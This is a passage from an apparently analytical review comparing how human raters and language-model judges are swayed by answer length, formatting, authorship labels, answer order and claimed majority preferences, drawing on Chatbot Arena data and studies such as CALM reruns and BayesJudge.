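Even a modest preference can reorder a close leaderboard. When length and formatting were controlled for, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone would have put Grok-2-mini 15th.

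Voters may have preferred the longer answers because they were better. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and better. Controlling for each model's strength doesn't separate length from quality, because the same model may show its working on one question and skip it on the next. γ therefore includes both any bias towards length and the value of what the extra words add.

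Raw win rates make the preference for longer answers look stronger. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a similar leaderboard, answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. These rates don't account for which model wrote the answer, and 2,000 tokens is a very large gap.

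Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, in a regression that controlled for length and formatting. The company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more thorough work. Length might also impress people as a sign of effort before they have read the text. But Scale AI acknowledges that slower models may write better answers in ways the regression doesn't measure.

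In a blog post, Liu (2026) analysed 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes using a regression that included features of the text, such as word count, but not which models had written the answers. The coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14 when Liu looked only at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the raw preference for long answers therefore seems to arise because stronger models write more. Restricting the comparison to models with similar win rates may overcorrect, though, because some models owe part of their high win rate to their long answers.

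When two models were evenly matched, Liu's style features distinguished a win from a loss 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu therefore overstates the effect in concluding that formatting decides the winner between such models.

An average coefficient, like a rate of 52%, can hide opposite preferences. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted Chatbot Arena votes with a model that lets tastes vary between users and between prompts. Users differed mostly over style, including wordiness, tone and readability. A user can state such a preference in the prompt, for example by asking for a concise Python script.

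Voters apparently kept favouring the longer of two answers even as answers in general grew longer. The average answer in Caoui's data grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 between April and July 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

### Making the worse answer longer

An experimenter can go further than a regression by changing an answer's length and asking the same people again. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this after finding that the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of its original pairs, which were deliberately generated to differ in quality. Human annotators preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time, which could mean that they recognised quality, liked length, or both.

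For the follow-up, the creators regenerated each worse answer to make it longer than the better one. Annotators who had judged the original pairs then judged the new ones. In a simple model, the preference for the better answer is Q + L in the first round and Q − L after the lengths are reversed, where L is the contribution of length and Q is that of everything else. Half the difference between the two results then estimates L, and half their sum estimates Q.

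This works only if the reversal changes length and nothing else. *JudgmentBench* notes that quality may change too, because a model that has to write more may add useful analysis, and choosing outputs by word count may change their quality in other ways. L would then include some of the value of the new material, or the harm done by new padding. The padded lists that Zheng and colleagues gave to machine judges avoid most of this problem, and researchers could show them to people too.

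### Bright snacks and short glances

Psychologists can make an option more prominent without changing the option itself. In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2011) asked seven hungry people to rank 15 snacks, such as crisps and chocolate bars, by preference. Each person then made 1,050 choices between two snacks, shown on the left and right of a screen. Eight other items surrounded each snack, as in a crowded vending machine. In every trial, one of the two snacks stayed at full brightness while the experimenters dimmed everything else to 65%.

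The snacks stayed on screen for between 70 and 500 milliseconds before a pattern covered them. Participants chose by looking towards the side they wanted, and at the end they ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial. Because participants had ranked the snacks earlier, the experimenters had a separate record of what they liked, which studies of answer length usually lack.

When participants saw the snacks for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced their choices more than their own preferences did. Preference had the larger influence at longer exposures, but brightness still had a significant effect at 500 milliseconds. At that exposure, participants chose a snack they strongly preferred 90.4% of the time if it was the bright one, and more than 70% of the time if the other snack was. When the two snacks were closer in the ranking, participants chose the brighter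 snack over the one they preferred at least 40% of the time.

Milosavljevic and colleagues also compare the effect of brightness with that of a one-place difference in the ranking. They report that brightness had over 200% more influence than one place at the shortest exposures and about a quarter as much at the longest. But their regression included only which snack a participant preferred, not by how many places, so the comparison seems to be with preferring a snack at all. That would make the effect of brightness larger than their wording implies.

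Distraction made the effect of brightness last longer. In a second experiment, five people kept a running count while choosing, adding one when a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. Preference clearly outweighed brightness only when the snacks stayed visible for a second and a half, and brightness still had an effect then. The results were similar when the same five people later chose by pressing a key.

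Seven and five participants are very few, though each participant in the first experiment made over a thousand choices. That many choices can measure one person's habits precisely, but they give little evidence of how much people differ. *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* is somewhat reassuring because it found that salience affected choices between two foods among Mechanical Turk workers, the same kind of people who judged answers in the 2023 study.

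The proposed explanation is that bright items draw the eye and hold it for longer, and that people tend to value an appealing item more the longer they look at it. Readers also spend longer looking at a long answer, so salience in the psychologist's sense could explain some of the preference for length. However, attention seems to help only items that people already find appealing, and a reader who spends longer on a bad answer may find more faults in it.

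Brightness may matter less for AI answers than for snacks, mainly because people have more time to judge them. The 2023 crowd workers spent about a minute and a half on each comparison, roughly 60 times the longest exposure in the snack experiments. Prominence could still matter indirectly by influencing which answer someone reads first. It might have a larger effect on chatbot users who skim two replies and vote.

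### Has anyone tested this on AI answers?

No published experiment seems to have made one of two AI answers brighter, larger or more colourful for human judges while keeping the text and its formatting the same. Experimenters have added formatting such as headings and lists without changing an answer's content, but this also makes the text easier to follow, so a preference for the formatted answer isn't due to prominence alone.

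In the nearest test outside AI, Thomas and colleagues showed untrained judges a neon green page of search results. Only a minority preferred it, whichever side of the screen it was on. But the colour made the text hard to read, so this doesn't show that prominence has no appeal. An experiment on prominence has to make an answer stand out without making it less legible.

A pale tint behind one answer would probably be enough to test whether people favour the more prominent answer. Each judge would see the same two answers twice, in the same positions, with the tint behind a different answer each time. Some pairs would be repeated with the tint unchanged, to measure how often judges change their choice anyway. Giving half of the judges a time limit would test whether prominence matters only to people in a hurry.

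## Experiments in which people and models judged the same cues

When people and models judge the same texts with the same cues, the cues sway models more in some experiments and people more in others. Labels saying whether a person or an AI wrote a text influenced models much more than people in a test of literary style, but much less in a test of logic. Only the first result fits the common view that models merely exaggerate human biases.

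*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues compared people and models in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) and found judges vulnerable to misinformation, signs of authority and attractive formatting. Several newer studies change only who the judge thinks wrote the text.

### Queneau or GPT-4

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one short story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Judges saw both texts for a style, such as Cockney or science fiction, and chose the better match. The 556 human participants judged five pairs each, and 13 models judged every pair three times in each condition.

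One group of people saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels, with Queneau's text labelled as GPT-4's and vice versa. Nobody saw the same pair twice, so memory could not affect the result, unlike in the 2023 study.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4's text, no labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Chose GPT-4's text, true labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Chose GPT-4's text, swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
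| Gain when the human label changes sides, in points | 13.7 | 34.3 |

In the popularity experiments, the equivalent gain among people was 10 to 35 points. The effect of the human label was near the bottom of that range for people and near the top for models. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average. Their effects were equivalent to gains of roughly 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick and nearly 70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the experiment ran in 2025.

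Comparing groups shows the net shift in verdicts but not how many verdicts changed. A second experiment measured both for models by having 14 of them judge the same pairs under true and swapped labels. The models changed their choice in 32.5% of pairs, and the net shift toward the human label was 25.8 points. They therefore followed the human label both times in about 29% of pairs and went against it both times in about 3%. Indecision would have produced a much more even split.

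The labels in the first experiment were not evenly matched, since one named a celebrated author and the other a chatbot. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in models. Some of the human effect may have come from respect for Queneau, in which case plain labels would widen the gap between people and models.

People also seem to have resisted the label when they could check the text against a rule. One style was a lipogram, here a text without the letter e, and GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. Models chose this failed attempt 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% when it was credited to a person. Among people, the share fell from 39% to 18%. With just over 30 people in each group, that fall could be due to chance, but people showed no sign of excusing the mistake because they thought a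 person had made it.

### Faulty arguments with a human label

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 workers on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Each worker rated 32 comments from 1 to 5, and half of the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Workers rated each comment separately rather than comparing them in pairs.

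Each worker belonged to one of five groups of about 100 people. Four groups each read a different label for the author of all the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. The fifth saw no label. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance. Nahar and colleagues then gave the same comments, labels and rating scales to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

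| Judge | Sound comments: no label / human / AI | Faulty comments: no label / human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.87 / 3.77 / 3.81 | 2.40 / 3.35 / 2.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.52 / 3.50 / 3.23 | 2.72 / 2.83 / 2.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.67 / 3.67 / 3.46 | 2.33 / 2.41 / 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.94 / 3.00 / 2.67 | 2.20 / 2.22 / 2.18 |

The human label raised people's ratings of faulty comments by almost one point and hardly affected their ratings of sound ones. People rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than faulty ones without a label, but only 0.42 points higher with the human label. "Human with AI assistance" had the same effect as "human", while "AI with human assistance" had about as little effect as "AI".

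Nahar and colleagues measure the label's influence on this gap with partial eta squared, the share of variation that an effect explains after excluding variation due to other effects. It was 0.44 for people and below 0.01 for the models. They conclude that this kind of bias is mainly a human weakness in judging fallacies, and describe the models as stable across labels.

The word "stable" slightly overstates the result. All three models gave higher average ratings under the human label than under the AI label, for both sound and faulty comments. They did so again when the prompt asked them to reason step by step and when it told them to act as experts in logic, so all 18 comparisons went in the same direction. None was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests, and they are not independent because they used the same comments, but the label's overall effect on the models was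 small and significant.

The human label raised the ratings of only the faulty comments. A label that raised all ratings equally wouldn't change which of two comments won, but this one would probably make people worse at choosing between a sound comment and a faulty one, even if both carried it. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make that choice, so the effect on pairwise choices is less certain than the effect on ratings.

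### Do models exaggerate what people do?

The models exaggerated people's bias only when judging the literary passages. For the faulty comments, replacing the AI label with the human label raised people's ratings by 0.82 points and the models' by only 0.04 to 0.25. For the sound comments, the models favoured the human label by 0.21 to 0.33 points, but people showed no such preference.

The labels also seem to have affected people and models differently. The human label made people more lenient than they were with no label. For the models, most of the difference on sound comments came from the AI label, which lowered their ratings, while the human label left their ratings about the same as with no label.

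In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people and eight models to rate how much they trusted answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o. People gave an average of 3.80 out of 5 under a human label and 3.67 under an AI label. All eight models also gave higher ratings under the human label. The models, but not the people, also rated answers with a meaningless placeholder in place of the label. These ratings were closer to the models' ratings under the human label than to those under the AI label.

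Two of the eight models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the small effects in the fallacy test do not mean that these models ignore labels in general. The difference may come from the questions asked. It is reasonable to consider who wrote a health answer when deciding whether to trust it, but authorship has no bearing on whether an argument is logical. The models' ratings reflected this distinction better than people's did.

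Another possible explanation is that judges rely on labels when quality is hard to see. People can easily spot a forbidden letter but often miss a fallacy, and even the experts who checked the fallacy dataset disagreed about many of its comments. Models in 2025 were poor at counting letters, so this could also explain their leniency towards the lipogram. But it doesn't fit the models' ratings of the news comments. Without labels, all three models separated sound comments from faulty ones less clearly than people did, yet the labels barely changed their ratings.

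### Stronger biases or steadier judges

A model can also seem more biased than people because its verdicts are less noisy. A person who half-reads two answers and often guesses will respond only weakly to any cue, including quality. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) provides a way to check this because it measured judges' reactions to length and to factual errors in the same experiment.

One experiment used GPT-4 to write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the number and severity of factual errors, and the quality of the English. One faulty answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 Mechanical Turk workers compared the answers in pairs, in both orders and with ties allowed. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

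Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The table converts these ratings into expected win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer beats one with several major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Correct long answer beats correct short one | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
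| Long answer with several minor errors beats correct short one | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |

Relative to its sensitivity to major errors, GPT-4 favoured longer answers less than the crowd workers did. It looks far more biased towards length than people in the second row, but it was also far more likely to reject major errors. In rating points, the advantage of being longer was almost twice the advantage of avoiding major errors for crowd workers, but only about 60% of it for GPT-4.

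The third row is a fairer test of whether length biases a judge, and both models did worse on it than people. Experts split evenly between the long answer with minor errors and the short correct one, while the models chose the long one about two-thirds of the time. But the instructions asked judges to consider the level of detail, so preferring the long answer wasn't entirely unreasonable.

In a much larger and more recent comparison, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) had four open models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions that researchers had already judged. A regression then estimated how citations, length and content affected the choices. When its lead in source variety grew by one standard deviation, the first answer became 1.8 percentage points more likely to win among researchers and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely among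 the models. But all the models also responded more strongly than people to content that the other answer lacked, as more consistent judges would.

But steadiness can't explain why two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers when the researchers, if anything, slightly preferred shorter ones. The models also differed on the number of citations. An equivalent increase in citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning among researchers and a 12.8-point lower chance with Skywork, a model trained to judge answers, but had no significant association with Gemma's or Qwen's choices. The regression used existing answers, so the citations may stand in for other qualities that it doesn't measure.

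### Bold type, links and references

Formatting is the closest thing in these studies to visual prominence. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed one feature at a time from chatbot answers and asked models to compare the original with the stripped version. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 76% and the one with a link 87%. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, and Zhang and colleagues didn't show these pairs to people.

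The evidence about people comes from about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The answers voters preferred contained more bold type and lists than the ones they rejected, but the difference was typically smaller than in a collection of GPT-4 verdicts. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, while voters did not. Because the voters and GPT-4 judged different answers, some of these differences may come from the answers themselves.

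Even if people and models judged identical answers, formatting would not be quite the same cue for both. Bold words stand out on a person's screen, but a model usually receives them as words between asterisks. A model that prefers bold type may have learned that good answers tend to contain it, which has little to do with bold type being eye-catching.

*Search Arena* (2025) collected public votes on chatbots that search the web. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded references without checking most of them, which suggests that an invented reference would often sway people too.

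### Expertise, effort and instructions

One objection to all these comparisons is that they test a particular group of people, with a certain level of knowledge, pay and patience, against models given a particular prompt, rather than people against models in general.

Expertise clearly affects judgements. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers and experts had the same instructions but agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa for GPT-4 and Claude-1 was 0.51. The experts also differed from the others in their order effect. They favoured the second answer, as the HelpSteer2 annotators did, while both models favoured the first. On major errors, the experts were much closer to Claude-1 than to the crowd workers. Similarly, the researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred citations that supported the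 claims attached to them, whereas the public voters in Search Arena did not.

Effort is harder to separate from bias, because a label can change how carefully people read. Nahar and colleagues found that workers told that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, finished about three minutes sooner than the others, or six seconds per comment. Sun and colleagues used eye tracking and found that participants looked at the answer more often when its label named an AI. If people read less carefully when they trust the author, better pay might reduce the label's effect. A model can't save time by skipping part of the prompt, although it may give some parts little weight.

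Instructions explain less of the difference between people and models in the fallacy test, where both received nearly the same instructions and extra prompting hardly changed the effect of the labels. Instructions may matter more for formatting and length. In Zhang and colleagues' data, when GPT-4 gave a general preference, the answers it preferred were on average 36% longer than those it rejected. The difference was 13% in another dataset, where GPT-4 first scored helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately, and 20% for Chatbot Arena voters. GPT-4 therefore seems to exaggerate the voters' preference for longer answers in the first dataset but not in the second. The answers also differed between datasets, so the instructions may account for only part of the difference between GPT-4's two results.

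When Wu and Aji asked judges for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became much better at penalising factual errors, but crowd workers didn't improve significantly.

The reply therefore weakens any general claim about human and machine minds. It matters less to a developer deciding whether to replace crowd workers with a model, because differences in expertise, effort and instructions are part of that choice.

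### Is a label like a majority?

A source label, a fake reference and an invented majority all give the judge a reason to prefer an answer without reading it closely, but they are different kinds of evidence. "85% of people believe that System A is better" is a claim about the question the judge has to answer. "Written by a human" describes the author, so the judge has to guess what it implies about quality. A reference supports a particular statement, and a judge with access to the source could check it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in machine judges, accordingly lists deference to authority and to majorities as separate biases.

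The results for labels and references are only indirect evidence about the bandwagon effect. They show that people and models can respond differently to information attached to an answer, but a judge who ignores an author's name might still prefer the answer that most others chose.

The fallacy test gives a small reason not to treat such cues as interchangeable. Some of its comments argued that a claim was true because most people believed it, and Nahar and colleagues' workers rated these among the least logical. The crowd workers of 2023, however, often followed a note about what most people preferred. The first group had just read a short introduction to fallacies and saw the majority's view in an argument they had to criticise, whereas the second group saw it in a note from the people paying them.

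## How machine judges changed between 2023 and 2026

Most machine judges that researchers have compared with people are now out of date. In October 2026, five newer language models hardly reacted to the order of two answers, although an invented majority preference still swayed most of them slightly. Other 2026 judges still showed a clear order effect. Models that return only probabilities changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, picked the second answer in both orders for about four in five pairs.

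### The order effect in 2023

In 2023, machine judges usually showed a strong order effect. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs and GPT-4 in 30%. The test was hard because each pair consisted of two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, which often differed little in quality.

Larger models tended to be less swayed by order. In *RLAIF*, a study of training chatbots on preferences from AI, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. When the two answers were swapped, the largest model chose the same position again in 18% of cases, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so the smallest model did worse than chance. A judge that ignored the answers and picked one position two-thirds of the time would have about the same rate as the smallest model, since (2/3)²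 + (1/3)² is 0.56.

### Rerunning the tests on newer models

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran most of the tests in CALM, the benchmark that *Justice or Prejudice?* introduced. Each test starts with a question and two answers, one known to be better.

The tests covered seven language models and eight typed decision models. Two of the language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had been judges in the original CALM study and were still available. The other five were from 2026. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text.

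The order and bandwagon tests used 439 questions from public training datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The bandwagon test added a sentence after the answers claiming that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the assistant that gave the rejected answer.

The padding tests used 500 maths and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two correct answers to each, one clear and one muddled. The muddled answer to a question about the price of a pen, for instance, concludes that "the pen's a dollar, dude". GPT-4 Turbo then lengthened one of the answers with phrases that added no information.

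Lukassen and colleagues corrected two weaknesses in CALM. CALM always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. They put the better answer first in only half of the items. CALM also padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalised padding would always have chosen correctly. In a separate test, they padded the better answer as well.

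They measured each effect by its excess over plain repetition. To see how much of the excess might be due to chance, they resampled the test items 10,000 times and took the range covering the middle 95% of the results. They called an effect a bias only if the whole range was above 5 verdicts in 100.

The threshold is needed because some judges almost never change a verdict by chance, so even a few changes are statistically significant. A result counts as unclear when the range includes 5. Of 88 combinations of a probability-only model and a test, 81 showed a significant effect, but only 43 passed the threshold.

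### Order in the language models

The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each language model changed. The last column gives the net effect of position on an answer's chances, in points. It has two values because Lukassen and colleagues report the effects of moving the better and worse answers separately.

| Judge | Changed after a swap | Changed on repetition | Excess (95% range) | Position favoured, in points |
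|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4 | 37 (32 to 42) | First, 42 and 36 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 5 | 21 (17 to 25) | First, 22 and 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 (1 to 5) | First, 0 and 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 (1 to 6) | Second, 0 and 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 (−1 to 3) | First, 2 and 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 10) | First, 6 and 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 9) | No steady lean |

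The decline in lean from the two older judges is too large to be due to chance. Four of the newer models lean by two points or less, about the same as the 2023 crowd workers. Qwen still favours the first answer by six to eight points, slightly more than the HelpSteer2 annotators favoured the second.

None of the five models counts as biased, but the test hasn't ruled out a bias in Claude Sonnet, Qwen or Claude Haiku. Their ranges include 5, which makes their results unclear under the study's rule. Qwen and Haiku are also less reliable than their excess suggests, because a swap changed 15% of their verdicts. Most of those verdicts would also have changed if the comparisons had been repeated without a swap.

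### A claimed majority still has some effect

The next table shows the bandwagon and padding results. The last three columns give the change in how often the judge chose the majority-backed or padded answer.

| Judge | Majority: excess (95% range) | Shift to the majority's answer, in points | Shift to a padded worse answer | Shift to a padded better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 (11 to 18) | +17 | +13 | +9 |
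| GPT-4o | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (0 to 2) | +1 | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 (4 to 9) | +8 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 (4 to 7) | +7 | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 (3 to 9) | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 (1 to 6) | +5 | −1 | −18 |

None of the five models of 2026 exceeds the threshold for a bandwagon bias, but only GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly below it. With a threshold of 2 in 100, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Qwen would all count as biased. Random changes in a model's choices should roughly cancel out in the shift, yet four of the five models moved five to nine points towards the answer that the majority backed.

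If the claim had as large an effect when it backed the better answer, moving it from one answer to the other would change an answer's chance of being chosen by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points in these four models. That would be in the lower part of the 10-to-35-point range for people.

It is also doubtful that the best judges have improved on this test. GPT-4's verdicts never moved with the majority in the 2023 study, and GPT-4o shows no net shift here. The improvement is over weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which changed 14% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was 60% and 25% when it was 90%. The typical model of 2026 changed 7% and 11%.

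Some models explicitly dismissed the majority opinion. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy and chose the better answer. However, its verdicts still shifted by eight points overall, so the sentence about the majority may have influenced it in other cases.

### Padding went from an advantage to a handicap

Some early judges preferred repetitive answers. In the padded-list test by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. By 2026 the preference had reversed. All five newer models chose the better answer less often when it was padded, and their typical accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo still preferred padding, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 95%.

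Lukassen and colleagues count the newer models' reaction as a bias, since the padded answer was still meant to be the better one and the prompt told judges to ignore length. That is debatable, because the better answer was distinguished from the worse one by its clarity, and padding made it less clear. A careful human reader might also change their mind.

A judge can favour extra information and still mark down repetition, so the result also does not show that newer models disfavour long answers in general. In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, two open models strongly preferred longer answers to scientific questions, but those answers differed in content.

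Order effects have weakened, but the newer models are no less biased overall than GPT-4o. Across the study's twelve tests, the average excess was 14.0 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the typical model of 2026. Emotional tone had the strongest effect. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the newer models' typical accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Adding an invented citation to an answer made every language model less likely to choose it, except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which became more likely to.

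These two results may overstate the bias. The emotional rewrites could also have made the answers less clear, and some of the invented citations were implausible enough to justify distrust, such as one that attributes a remark about birds leaving the nest to Nelson Mandela.

### Judges that return only probabilities

Typed decision models are attractive as judges because they are cheap and fast. A typical one costs about 1/37 as much as a 2026 language model. Six of the eight models in the study repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the order and bandwagon questions, but all eight showed an order bias under the study's rule, and five showed a bandwagon bias.

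| Model | Order: excess | Position favoured, in points | Majority: excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 8 | Second, 5 and 6 | 20 |
| Kev 4B | 19 | Second, 7 and 16 | 19 |
| Tev1 4B | 24 | Second, 19 and 17 | 4 |
| Solar Decide | 15 | First, 14 and 17 | 3 |
| D1 | 12 | First, 8 and 11 | 7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8 | Neither | 26 |
| Clef | 14 | Second, 7 and 9 | 27 |
| Clef Flash | 19 | Second, 14 and 12 | 12 |

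The size of a model's order effect doesn't predict the size of its bandwagon effect. Tev1 has the largest order effect but almost no bandwagon effect, while Perplexity Decider has no net lean towards either position but has one of the largest bandwagon effects.

Lukassen and colleagues' data partly contradict their claim that the order effect has almost disappeared from the language models of 2026 while the probability-only models "show it in full". Clef is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that its developers trained to return probabilities, so the two can be compared closely. A swap changed about the same share of verdicts in both, 13.9% for Clef and 14.8% for Qwen. Qwen's excess is 6 and Clef's is 14 only because Qwen also changes many verdicts when a comparison is repeated without a swap.

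The leans are also similar in size, though Qwen's favours the first answer and Clef's the second. Turning Qwen into Clef therefore seems to have made its verdicts more repeatable and reversed its lean, without making it much more sensitive to order. Tev1 and Kev are better evidence that this type of model still shows the order effect, since they changed about 24% and 19% of their verdicts after a swap.

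The difference in bandwagon effects is harder to dismiss. Beyond chance, the majority changed 6 in 100 verdicts for Qwen, compared with 27 for Clef and 26 for Perplexity Decider, which also comes from Qwen. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is the extra training, the form of the request, the lack of a written explanation or the way the verdict is read from the model.

A second experiment suggests that the format of the request affects how often Clef follows the majority. In the main test, Clef received the question, the answers and the claim about the majority as one block of text. When Lukassen and colleagues put the same words into separate labelled fields, the share of Clef's verdicts changed by the claim fell from 27% to 7%. This format helped Perplexity Decider much less, and made Tev1 slightly more likely to follow the majority.

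### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the second position

*BayesJudge*, also from October 2026, shows that a current language model can have an order effect as large as any from 2023. The paper presents a statistical method for combining human and machine verdicts and tests it on SummEval, a collection of summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three language models compared 1,000 pairs of these summaries, each in both orders.

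| Judge | Verdict changed with order | First both times | Second both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Haiku favours the second answer by a net 79 points, slightly more than the 75 points by which Claude-v1 favours the first. The developers queried each order only once, so the excess can't be calculated. But indecision can't explain Haiku's result, since an undecided judge would not choose the second position 794 times and the first only once.

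The statistical model in *BayesJudge* puts a number on the strength of the lean, with a position term like the one that Cai and colleagues use. Leaving ties aside, the log odds of picking the first summary are

2θ + 2β,

where θ is the first summary's lead in quality and β is the position term. The estimate of β was −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek. When two summaries are equally good, θ is 0, and the three models would pick the second one about 99%, 76% and 55% of the time. For Haiku to choose the first summary even half the time, that summary would have to be so good that an unbiased judge would pick it 99% of the time.

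### What could explain the difference?

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15 verdicts in 100 when the order of the two texts was swapped, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 91. The models judged different texts under different instructions, so the difference may not be due only to their being from different generations.

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lukassen and colleagues | *BayesJudge* |
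| Texts | Answers to user questions | Summaries of one article |
| Told to ignore order | Yes | No |
| Form of the reply | Short explanation, then a verdict | A single letter |
| Ties allowed | No | Yes |

The choice of model clearly matters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the same summaries with the same prompt as Haiku 4.5, but changed its verdict after a swap in only 14% of pairs. Haiku 4.5's sensitivity to order isn't limited to the news summaries in *BayesJudge*, although it may be more extreme there. When Cai and colleagues had 21 models judge pairs of chatbot answers, Haiku 4.5 was among the five that changed their verdicts most often after a swap. Those five also included a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

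The effect was probably larger because the pairs were close in quality. Eight people rated the summaries in SummEval, and *BayesJudge* turns their ratings into verdicts. On average, these verdicts were about as divided as an even split between two options. This suggests that many of the pairs were hard to separate, though some of the disagreement may come from careless rating.

The probability-only models provide better evidence about closeness because they give a probability for each verdict. A cue reversed 30% of their verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9, excluding the tests of emotional tone and of citations on the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a test of Jev in which a swap reversed 46% of the least certain verdicts but only 3 of the 1,293 most certain.

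But close pairs only allow a lean to decide the verdict. They can't explain why Haiku 4.5 had such a strong lean when DeepSeek, on the same pairs, had almost none. Haiku's result is even more surprising because a judge that found no difference between two summaries could have declared a tie.

Telling a judge to ignore the order may help, but it isn't enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o received the same instruction as the five newer models and still had a strong order effect, as did the probability-only models. Newer language models may follow the instruction better, in which case removing it would bring back some of their order effect, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't test their judges without it.

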